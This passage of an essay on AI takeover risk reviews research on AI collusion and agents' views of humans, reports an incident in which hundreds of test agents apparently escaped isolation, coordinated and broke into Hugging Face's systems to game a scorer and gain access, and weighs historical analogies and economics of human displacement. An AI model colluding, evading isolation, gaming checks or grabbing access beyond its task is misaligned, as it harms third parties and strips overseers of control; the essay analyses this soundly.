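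AI systems seem more likely to act together if copies of one model do most of the important work, since Ngo expects such copies to share goals. A copy that concluded it should deceive its owner could reasonably guess that the other copies had concluded the same, so it would not have to search for like-minded allies as a human conspirator would.

However, AI systems with the same weights don't necessarily share a goal. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, with each side trying to beat an identical opponent. Whether copies cooperate depends on whether their goal refers to the system that has it. Two copies conflict if each has the goal of winning the game itself, but they will work together, even without loyalty to each other, if both have the goal of keeping a certain coral reef alive.

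Copies also have an unusual reason to cooperate even when their aims conflict. Suppose two agents must each choose, without communicating, whether to help or betray the other. They get 3 points each if both help and 1 point each if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent facing a stranger scores higher by betraying, whatever the stranger does. But an agent that knows its partner is an exact copy in the same position can expect the partner to make the same choice, so it can expect 3 points if it helps and 1 if it betrays. Philosophers dispute whether this is a good reason to help, since neither choice causes the other. In practice, copies with different instructions and histories are rarely in exactly the same position.

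We cannot determine from arguments like these how AI systems will behave in groups. Some evidence now exists, but most of it can be explained in more than one way.

### A taste for machine prose

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models favour the writing of other language models. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own descriptions of the same items. The same five models then acted as shopping or research assistants and chose between a human description and a machine one. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

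When GPT-4 had written the machine text, the models chose it much more often than human judges did, especially for products:

| Items | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The weakest part of the study is the human comparison, which was meant to rule out that the machine text was simply better. Laurito and colleagues used only 13 judges, six for each kind of item, and all were research assistants rather than shoppers. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film text, models and people preferred it at nearly the same rate, 56% and 57%.

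Some models tend to pick whichever text comes first, which may also have hidden part of their preference for machine text. If a model picks the first text regardless of content in 80% of cases, and picks the machine text in 90% of the rest, then it will pick the machine text 58% of the time when each pair is shown in both orders (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), and its strong preference will look mild.

Nobody told the models who had written each text. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal, Zekai Yu pointed out that the bias might therefore come from something other than recognising an AI author. The original paper does not assume recognition either, and suggests a halo effect in which a text's style makes a model rate the product more highly.

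If models did recognise and favour their own kind, one would expect each to favour its own writing most. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the original data, using the equation

y = μ + a + b + γ

Here y is how often a model chose a machine text over the human one, and μ is the average over all pairs of writer and chooser. The term a measures how much the writer's text appeals to every model, b measures how strongly the chooser leans towards machine text in general, and γ is a bonus that applies only when writer and chooser are the same model. (The full equation also has an error term.)

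The bonus was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Żatuchin shuffled the labels matching choosers to writers, 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a bonus at least as large. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true bonus of 5 points, so if the models favoured their own writing, they did so only slightly. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he warns that the answer matters to his business, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public data.

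So these models shared a taste in text rather than a loyalty. Familiarity may explain the taste, since other researchers have found that models give higher marks to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A person who grew up reading plain English prose may likewise prefer it without feeling any loyalty to the people who write it. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

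A shared preference could still harm people. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which job applicants or sellers might have to pay for AI help with their writing to get past an AI that screens it. In a more speculative scenario, AI agents would do business mainly with one another and gradually squeeze humans out of the economy. This could happen without any system intending it, so it shows how machines could put a class of people at a disadvantage without acting as a rival group.

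### What agents write about humans

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents set up by people post and reply to one another. It is a natural place to look for signs of whether AI systems are forming a group with a low opinion of humans. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) analysed 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments by 103,408 agents, taken from an archive of the site. The researchers searched the posts for sentences that might make a general claim about humans, found 17,343, and had GPT-5.1 sort them.

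Of these sentences, 5,248 made a general claim about humans' competence, morality, friendliness or independence. About 73% of the claims were negative, and most of the negative ones were about competence. Typical complaints were that humans are slow, forget things and can't check an agent's work. Another 5,695 sentences were mostly neutral remarks, such as that humans have debated consciousness for millennia. Including those, the negative share was around 40 to 46% throughout the period.

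A few posts went much further, describing human supervision as a leash or looking forward to a time when machines would replace humans. Xu and colleagues also tracked insulting labels such as "meatbags" across the site. Of the 36 posts that contained such a label and received comments, 11 had a commenter who used the same sort of label. Five of these commenters had never used one before. That might be how contempt spreads, though five commenters are very few.

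The numbers look less alarming given the size of the site. The candidate sentences came from 14,729 posts, about 1.4% of the total, although the search will have missed some. Xu and colleagues did not systematically compare what agents wrote about humans with what they wrote about other agents, so it is unclear whether the agents rated their own kind any higher. Complaints about humans also need not mean that agents intend to revolt, since people who design software also complain that users are slow and forgetful.

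It is also hard to know whose opinions these are. An owner can have an agent play a rebellious robot. Even without such a prompt, a model posting on a social network for machines can draw on a century of stories about what machines say when humans aren't listening. The paper acknowledges that some of the posts are performances and that agents may imitate one another's prompts, but argues that a performance can still influence agents that read it. That is true, but the study only observed the site and could not show that this happened.

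The agents also showed little tribalism among themselves. Xu and colleagues checked whether communities on the site were less welcoming to agents that usually posted elsewhere, as human communities often are to outsiders, and found little sign of it. Outsiders' posts often received more comments, apparently because they were longer and their authors were better known.

### The attack on Hugging Face

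The most serious evidence of AI systems acting together comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each supposedly cut off from the others. Some found a way to leave one another messages, and a large group then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

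About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, gave one another assignments, and made rules about who could change what. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. But some agents ignored requests to hold off, one posted under another's name by mistake, and several began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them.

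Their motives were much less grand than their organisation. The authors of the test estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many of the agents had been given impossible ones. They wanted to know how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

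| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of their analysis, was also one of the models in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

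The agents also mistakenly believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in answers they had already worked out.

The incident supports Omohundro and Russell more than Pinker and LeCun. Nobody had trained these agents to conquer anything, and their goal was as ordinary as fetching coffee. Yet two thirds of the sample sought equipment or access that might be useful later. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue."

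It is harder to say whether the agents were loyal to one another. Only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, but elsewhere agents took risks for what they called the "collective". Several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the rest. One had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it. After the others urged it on, it decided that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". An animal with a survival instinct would not reason like that, but the coffee robot might if it had already failed at its own task and, for some reason, cared about the others' tasks.

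Training could explain why an agent would care about the others' results. Wijk and colleagues report a researcher's comment that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but they did not investigate this. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single experimental model, so they had the same habits, and they were all facing the same test. Agents in that position might cooperate eagerly without forming a lasting movement.

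The figure of 700 out of 1,200 covers only agents that found the board, often because they were already looking for a way to cheat. They were not a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

There is little sign that the agents saw humans as the enemy. They often discussed how to get past automatic security checks but rarely how to hide from people, and most of their deception was aimed at the imaginary marker. When one agent asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to request data, another objected on ethical grounds and the first dropped the idea. But the agents didn't see humans as being in charge either. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting someone to what was going on, and none that did. A few reported problems to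 the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The agents bore Hugging Face no ill will, but that did not reduce the harm to it. Hundreds of systems can do serious damage together when all they share is the goal of passing a test, so a common goal can be dangerous without being permanent or directed against humanity. Taking control of the future would require a longer-lasting common goal. Most of these agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and the attack faded. As far as the investigators could tell, all or nearly all of the agents belonged to one company, so the incident is poor evidence about whether the systems of rival companies would cooperate.

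## Comparisons with gorillas, Neanderthals, conquered peoples and aliens

An argument by analogy infers that a case will turn out like a similar one whose outcome we know. Its strength depends on whether the two cases share the features that produced the outcome, and other resemblances hardly matter. For example, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960 but does little harm to unborn mice, although mice are similar enough to people to be standard laboratory animals. Small differences in a few proteins seem to protect them. Rabbits look no more like us than mice do, but they lack this protection and develop defects similar to those in children.

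People fear that humans will lose control to AI or die out. Comparisons with gorillas or the Aztecs support that fear only if whatever ruined them is also present with AI.

### Gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell described the gorilla problem. He wrote that around ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes this passage and applies it to an AI whose goal almost everyone opposes and nobody can change. The economist Edoardo Campanella added in the Taipei Times in 2024 that gorillas lost out through an accident of evolution, whereas humans would be creating their superiors on purpose.

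If the comparison holds, a less capable species should survive only where the more capable one lets it. Gorilla numbers fit this well. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels et al., 2018) used surveys of 59 sites in five countries to estimate that there were about 362,000 western lowland gorillas, which make up nearly all the world's gorillas. This was more than previously thought, but the number was falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that halves a population in about 25 years. According to WCS's *Massive Study Across Western Equatorial Africa Finds More Gorillas and Chimpanzees*, 80% of the region's great apes live outside protected areas.

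One eastern gorilla subspecies has declined while the other has grown. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that Grauer's gorillas have declined by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Mountain gorillas have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. The Virunga Mountains, one of the two areas where they live, had 242 in 1981, and CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) gives 480 for 2010 and 604 for the next census. Virunga National Park's *Recent survey shows continued growth* adds 459 in and around Bwindi, the other area, for a total of 1,063. A newer census apparently found more, but a Ugandan official said in October 2026 that the final results were not ready, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population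 grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

Mountain gorillas recovered because people guarded their forests, sent vets to treat the animals, and shared the money from tourism with nearby villages. But their forest is not growing. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) describes villagers planting trees for firewood and medicine outside Bwindi so they have less reason to cut trees inside it.

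This recovery is encouraging, but it supports Russell's point because it depends on human decisions about rangers, budgets and park boundaries. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. Mountain gorillas also make up only about three in every thousand gorillas. People protect them partly because tourists will pay to see them, and nobody knows whether an AI would have a similar reason to protect humans.

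The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why gorillas declined. Our species has lived in Africa for some 300,000 years, but the steep falls in gorilla numbers that researchers have measured happened in the last few decades. Human brains did not improve in that time, but guns, logging roads and mines spread. Intelligence does not explain all the deaths either, since Ebola also killed a great many western gorillas. Human technology and numbers put gorillas at our mercy, so the example supports the cultural account of human power better than the account based on individual intelligence.

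Gorillas also had no say in how humans turned out. Tegmark told The World that lions cannot predict how humans will trick them, or even understand how a rifle works. People may one day be as baffled by an AI's methods, but unlike lions, they can discuss the danger in advance.

### Neanderthals

In the same interview, Tegmark said that we were smarter than the Neanderthals and that this is why things went badly for them. Neanderthals are a closer parallel than gorillas in that they hunted the same animals as modern humans and sheltered in the same sorts of caves. But it is far less clear that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans.

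Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago. In *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), Tom Higham and colleagues dated remains from 40 sites and estimated that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Later finds of modern humans in France and Germany suggest a longer overlap, at least in places. Whatever the cause, the disappearance was slow compared with a takeover.

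One explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that there were too few of them. The genome of a Neanderthal woman from the Altai Mountains in Siberia shows that her parents were about as closely related as half-siblings. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, without any modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. When the researchers added the difficulty of finding a mate where few people lived and random variation in births and deaths, populations of every size could die out. They concluded that Neanderthals might have died out even if their minds had been identical to ours.

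Other models give competition a larger role. Axel Timmermann (2020) simulated both groups and found that abrupt climate swings and interbreeding were not enough to eliminate the Neanderthals. They disappeared at a realistic time only if modern humans were considerably better at getting food. The model represents this advantage as a number, which could reflect cleverer hunters, warmer clothes, larger groups that shared more, or many other things.

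Modern humans need not have had a large advantage over Neanderthals. Suppose the two populations started out equal in size and modern humans left 2% more descendants in each generation. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, they would outnumber Neanderthals by about 52 to 1 (1.02²⁰⁰). A difference too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime could have decided which population survived, so the Neanderthals' disappearance is poor evidence of a big gap in intelligence.

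There is also little direct evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans. Their brains were as large as ours. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) reviewed the archaeological evidence said to show that Neanderthals were inferior in technology, social life and thinking, and found none of it convincing. A 2022 experiment by Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the modern version of one gene, TKTL1, produces more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal version. Critics soon pointed out that a few living people carry the Neanderthal version.

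People with ancestry from outside Africa typically get 1 or 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so Neanderthals did not vanish completely. Tegmark may still be right that modern humans had some mental advantage over them, but researchers have not established it. If the Neanderthals' main weakness was their small population, humans today do not share that weakness, since there are eight billion of them.

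### Conquered peoples

In 2020 Kokotajlo compared an AI takeover to three early sixteenth-century conquests. He was answering people who thought an AI would need to be more powerful than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand soldiers, seized the main ports of the Indian Ocean within a few years.

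Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. Steel armour and horses helped, but Aztec warriors could kill a man in armour, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He thinks the invaders also had an advantage in strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had acquired from earlier conquests. They succeeded while fighting among themselves. Cortés was disobeying orders and had to defeat an army that his superiors sent to arrest him.

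Kokotajlo infers from this that an AI could take over even if its abilities were only somewhat better than its opponents', it knew little about the world at the start, and it had a tiny share of the world's resources. He imagines a conflict between human groups in which one group has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are ruling it.

Many historians would object that he leaves out disease. Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* (1972) and Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) stress that people in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out, and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his sons then fought a civil war over the succession.

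Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso. This is true, but Afonso took ports, where his ships' cannon were most effective, and never tried to rule the interior of India. In tropical Africa, malaria and yellow fever largely confined Europeans to the coast until the nineteenth century, even though they had the same weapons and cunning there as elsewhere. Kokotajlo at first said that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories of the conquests.

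Cortés's local allies complicate the story that five hundred men conquered an empire. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes how thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside the Spaniards because they had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. Kokotajlo himself puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. The story is also partly the version that the Spaniards preferred. They wrote many of the surviving accounts, and Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that they presented an exploitative project as a just war.

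But the allies make the comparison more useful for thinking about AI. An AI with no army would also need people to work for it, and people who hate one another might each believe they were using it. Robert Clive won control of Bengal for a trading company at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, largely by plotting with Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side.

Both sides in these conquests were human, and the Aztecs were no less intelligent than the Spaniards. One group can therefore overpower another without being a new species or having better brains. This makes an AI takeover look easier in one respect, since it may not require superintelligence. These conquests are also weaker evidence that intelligence decides who rules.

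People who share their conquerors' abilities can learn from them. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had served the Spanish governor of Chile, used what he had learned about cavalry to defeat and kill the governor in 1553. The Mapuche stayed independent for about three centuries. Japan, threatened by Western warships in the 1850s, copied Western industry and weapons and was never colonized. Humans facing an AI might have much less time to learn and might not be able to copy its skills.

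The conquests were catastrophes, but the conquerors did not completely replace the conquered peoples. The native population of central Mexico probably fell by more than 80% within a century, but over 1.6 million Mexicans still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

### Aliens and invasive species

Tegmark and Campanella compare the arrival of superintelligence to that of aliens. When The World asked Tegmark whether people could simply pull the plug, he answered that nobody could do that to an invading alien fleet. Russell tells a story in which an advanced civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply.

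Russell's story is a good criticism of a lack of preparation, but aliens are the weakest of the comparisons as evidence of what AI would do, because nobody has met one. Our expectations of aliens come from fiction, which often draws on human history. H. G. Wells opened *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by comparing the Martians' treatment of humans to the European destruction of the Tasmanians. The alien comparison therefore adds little to the comparison with conquered peoples.

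Carlsmith points out that "we get to build the aliens in question". Developers can test an AI, retrain it or decide not to make it, and because it learns from human writing, it would not be completely alien to us. But an AI that seems familiar may be harder to judge than a Martian. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the camp thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith writes that AI systems "will be wearing human costumes", because developers train them to seem human.

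Carlsmith also regrets how much the comparison with invaders leaves out. He thinks meeting a new kind of mind should call for curiosity and care as well as fear.

Invasive species provide better evidence about arrivals from outside, since there are thousands of cases. In 2023 the biodiversity panel IPBES counted more than 37,000 species that people have established in new regions, and found that over 3,500 of them, or nearly one in ten, do serious harm. It also found that invasive species played a major part in 60% of recorded extinctions.

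Invasive species that cause disasters are not especially clever. The brown tree snake reached Guam around 1950, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. Queensland's sugar industry released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles. The toads did not control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned the animals that tried to eat them. Their release is perhaps the closest match to what people fear from AI, because the industry expected to benefit and could not take the toads back.

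Humans have been an invasive species too. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues (2004) estimated that Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about 18% of its genera of large mammals late in the last ice age. Australia, where people arrived from outside, lost about 88% of its genera of large animals. Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to climate, but the pattern suggests that shared history protects the weaker side. AI develops among people, who can adapt to each version before the next if the versions do not come too fast. Today's AI systems also still rely on people for nearly all their copying, whereas a toad can breed without help.

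### Mother and infant

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, offered a more hopeful comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI so that it would care about people even when it was far more capable than them.

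Hinton's "only" is too strong, since patients direct surgeons and shareholders dismiss executives whose jobs they could not do. But those arrangements depend on courts and on rivals who want the job, while a mother gets up at night for her baby without either. Hinton wants a safeguard like hers, one that still works when nobody can enforce it.

Evolution produced the maternal instinct because mothers who neglected their infants left fewer descendants. In mammals it depends on hormones and particular brain circuits. Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt (1972) transferred blood from rats that had just given birth into virgin females, which began to care for pups within about 15 hours. Virgin females normally need several days with pups before they do this. Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2014) activated one group of neurons in male mice that had never mated, and the mice groomed pups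 instead of attacking them, as such males often do. The experiments support Hinton to the extent that they show caring is a separate mechanism that can be turned on without changing an animal's intelligence.

Nobody knows how to build such a mechanism into a large AI model so that it works in every situation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that developers reward a model for what it does but mostly don't know why it does it. A model that acts kindly in training might care about people, or it might have learned to seem caring because that is rewarded. Developers have one advantage over evolution, which took millions of years and countless infant deaths. They can try out many versions of a model, though this helps only if the failures show up in testing.

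Maternal care is also less dependable than Hinton's example suggests. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy collected evidence that mothers, including human mothers, sometimes abandon infants when food or help is scarce. The maternal instinct also responds to signals that other animals can fake. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times the warbler's size because the chick begs convincingly. An AI that cared about signs of human happiness might similarly produce those signs without making people happy.

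A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can make her feed it, but she decides where it lives and keeps dangerous things away from it. Children eventually grow up and run their own lives, but humans in the care of a superintelligence might never do so. Even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, people would be safe and loved but not in charge. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, disagreed with Hinton at the time and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

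An AI might also treat people well without any instinct to do so, if greater intelligence brought moral insight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this idea philosophically contested and adds that an AI could recognise moral truths without choosing to act on them.

### Unequal groups that left each other alone

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a legal scholar, objects that people who fear AI pick the frightening examples. In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, he argues that agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relationships:

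- Mutual benefit: gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone and hunt rodents.
- Avoidance: humans could try to exterminate jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else.
- Indifference: humans ignore most plankton.

He also argues that greater ability does not make extermination more likely. If new technology makes both killing jellyfish and avoiding them ten times cheaper, avoiding them is still the better choice. An AI could also talk to us, which we cannot do with ants, so it could find ways of trading with us that no two species have had before.

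The argument about costs is a useful corrective to stories in which the stronger side always attacks. It is sound for deliberate attacks, so long as both costs fall at the same rate, but it does not work for indifference. A farmer with a bulldozer clears far more forest than a farmer with an axe, but feels no more ill will towards the animals there. Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has wiped out rainforest species. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) notes that human damage to habitats has pushed species loss far above its natural rate, and that people have repeatedly favoured some human groups at the expense of most others.

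His count of peaceful relationships depends on which species he includes. Humans have driven very few plankton species to extinction, as far as anyone knows, but around a quarter of mammal species are threatened, and so is every species of great ape apart from us. Plankton are a suitable comparison if AI would have no use for anything we need, but large mammals would be a better guide to how it would treat us if it wanted our land and electricity.

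Stronger human groups also have a mixed record of sparing weaker ones. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, has survived for centuries surrounded by what is now Italy. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands had a tradition of settling disputes without killing. When about 900 Māori landed there in 1835, the Moriori decided not to fight, and the newcomers killed hundreds of them and enslaved the rest, even though the two peoples had common ancestors.

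A standard model of war, from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), helps explain the difference. Suppose two sides can divide 100 units of wealth or fight for all of it. The stronger side would win 90% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger side expects 80 from a war (0.9 × 100 − 10) and the weaker side expects 0. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 80 and 100 is better for both.

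They may still fail to agree. If the weaker side wrongly believes that it would win 40% of the time, it expects 30 from fighting and will not accept less. The stronger side wants at least 80, so their demands add up to more than the 100 units available. A deal can also fail because the stronger side is still growing and cannot be trusted to keep its word once it no longer needs to. Both problems would be serious with AI, whose abilities are hard to measure and may increase quickly. Even the peaceful outcomes leave the weaker side with at most 20 units, so avoiding a war with AI would not prevent disempowerment.

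Lasting peace between unequal groups therefore seems to need rules that still hold when the balance of power changes. *Societal and technological progress* starts from this idea and assumes that AI systems will never match human values perfectly. It discusses how to stop the remaining conflicts from turning violent, and treats power-seeking AI as part of the wider problem of any group gaining too much power. San Marino can rely on treaties and on neighbours who respect them, but nobody has yet made such arrangements with an AI or knows whether one would keep them.

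| Comparison | What happened | What AI may share | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Most are declining, but some recover under protection | Power over another species' habitat | Gorillas did not design humans |
| Neanderthals | They died out, leaving some DNA | Competition for resources | They were few and perhaps no less intelligent |
| Aztecs and Incas | They lost their empires and most of their people | A small force that recruits local allies | Disease did much of the damage |
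| Aliens | Nobody has met any | Unfamiliar minds | People build and train AI |
| Invasive species | Nearly one in ten newcomers does serious harm | Arrival where defences are lacking | Invaders breed without human help |
| Mother and infant | Mothers usually care for infants | A large gap in ability | Evolution built the instinct |

These comparisons show that a more capable or better-placed group can displace another, sometimes without hating it and sometimes without being more intelligent. A takeover by AI is therefore possible, but the comparisons cannot be used to estimate how likely it is, because the estimate would depend on the examples chosen and because the weaker side did not design and train the stronger one in any of them.

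## From being outperformed to being replaced

AI could beat people at every task and still leave them numerous, rich and in charge. A world without us requires further premises, and much of the disagreement about a successor species concerns those premises, not how capable AI will become. Five outcomes often get confused:

| Outcome | What it means | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Being outperformed | AI does people's tasks better than they do | AI keeps improving, including at work that is hard to test |
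| Losing economic value | People cannot earn enough to live on | Buyers don't mind who does the work, and AI does it for less than a person needs to live |
| Disempowerment | People survive without effective influence over what happens to them | Their influence depended on their work, or someone takes it away, and other protections fail |
| Extinction | No humans remain | Something kills people everywhere or takes what they need to live, and nobody able to stop it does so |
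| Changing into something else | People or their descendants become partly or wholly digital | The technology works, and nearly everyone adopts it |

Losing work, losing political power, going extinct and being replaced by AI are different outcomes, and one need not lead to the next. A pensioner earns no wages but still votes, and a well-paid engineer in a dictatorship has no say in who governs. Extinction also need not mean replacement by AI. An engineered virus could kill everybody while they still had jobs, and machines that still needed people would soon stop too. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, claims that AI could never replace us. That argument is weak because it relies partly on the idea that language models cannot act on the physical world.

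Disempowerment is the hardest of the five to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if faulty trading programs threw the food supply into chaos. They can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, like a driver who picks the destination but lets a navigation app choose the turns. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if the survivors have no realistic way to get their influence back. Handing decisions to AI is therefore not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still reverse it.

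### Chess players and horses

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. The best chess programs are now rated about 3,600 on computer rating lists, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales don't match exactly, but if they did, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games against one of these programs. People still kept playing chess. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million.

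Horses did much worse. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses this collapse as an example of what happens to a weaker partner when the stronger one stops needing it. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and under two million by 1924. He points out that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

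The difference is mainly in what the buyer wanted. A farmer wanted a plough pulled and did not care what pulled it, but a chess fan wants to watch two people struggle, so a program that plays better moves is no substitute. The number of horses has recovered a little for the same reason. The country had about 6.7 million in 2023, mostly for riding, racing and shows, which people enjoy because a horse is involved.

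But chess offers little evidence about how people would make a living, since nearly all of those 100 million members play for fun and support themselves with other work.

Chess also had a stage at which people and machines worked best together. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts a similar stage in the economy, in which people compete against human–AI teams before they compete directly against AI agents. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

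### Comparative advantage

Economists have an old reply to the comparison with horses. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024, arguing that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited.

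Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 A or 1 B, and an AI can make 100 A or 10 B. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 A for each B it makes, whereas the person gives up only 1. If they trade at 5 A for each B, the person can spend the hour making a B and end up with 5 A instead of 1. The AI's owner gets a B for 5 A instead of giving up 10 A to make it. Any rate between 1 and 10 A for each B leaves both better off.

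The person also has to stay alive for that hour, which takes land and energy. Suppose the same land and energy would yield 20 A if used to run AI. Their price will then rise to about 20 A, and a person who earns 5 A cannot pay it. Bargaining harder won't help, because nobody will give more than 10 A for a B. In terms of B, this land and energy could produce 2 B through AI but only 1 B through the person.

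The trade is still good for both sides, but the amount of AI is no longer fixed. Once owners can turn land and energy into more AI, people have to compete with it for the means to live, as horses competed with tractors for farmers' money. Smith notes this exception himself.

Better AI widens the gap. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both goods, it still gives up 10 A to make a B, so the ceiling on the person's wage stays the same. But the land and energy she needs could now yield 200 A. Technology could also help her by reducing what she needs. In the original example, if she could be fed and housed with a fifth of the resources, the cost would fall to 4 A, which she could afford until AI improved again.

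Nobody knows the real figures. A human body runs on about 100 watts, much less than one leading AI chip, but the average American uses roughly ninety times as much energy as their body does once heating, transport and industry are included. For now, chips limit the supply of AI more than farmland does.

### Ownership, law and transfers

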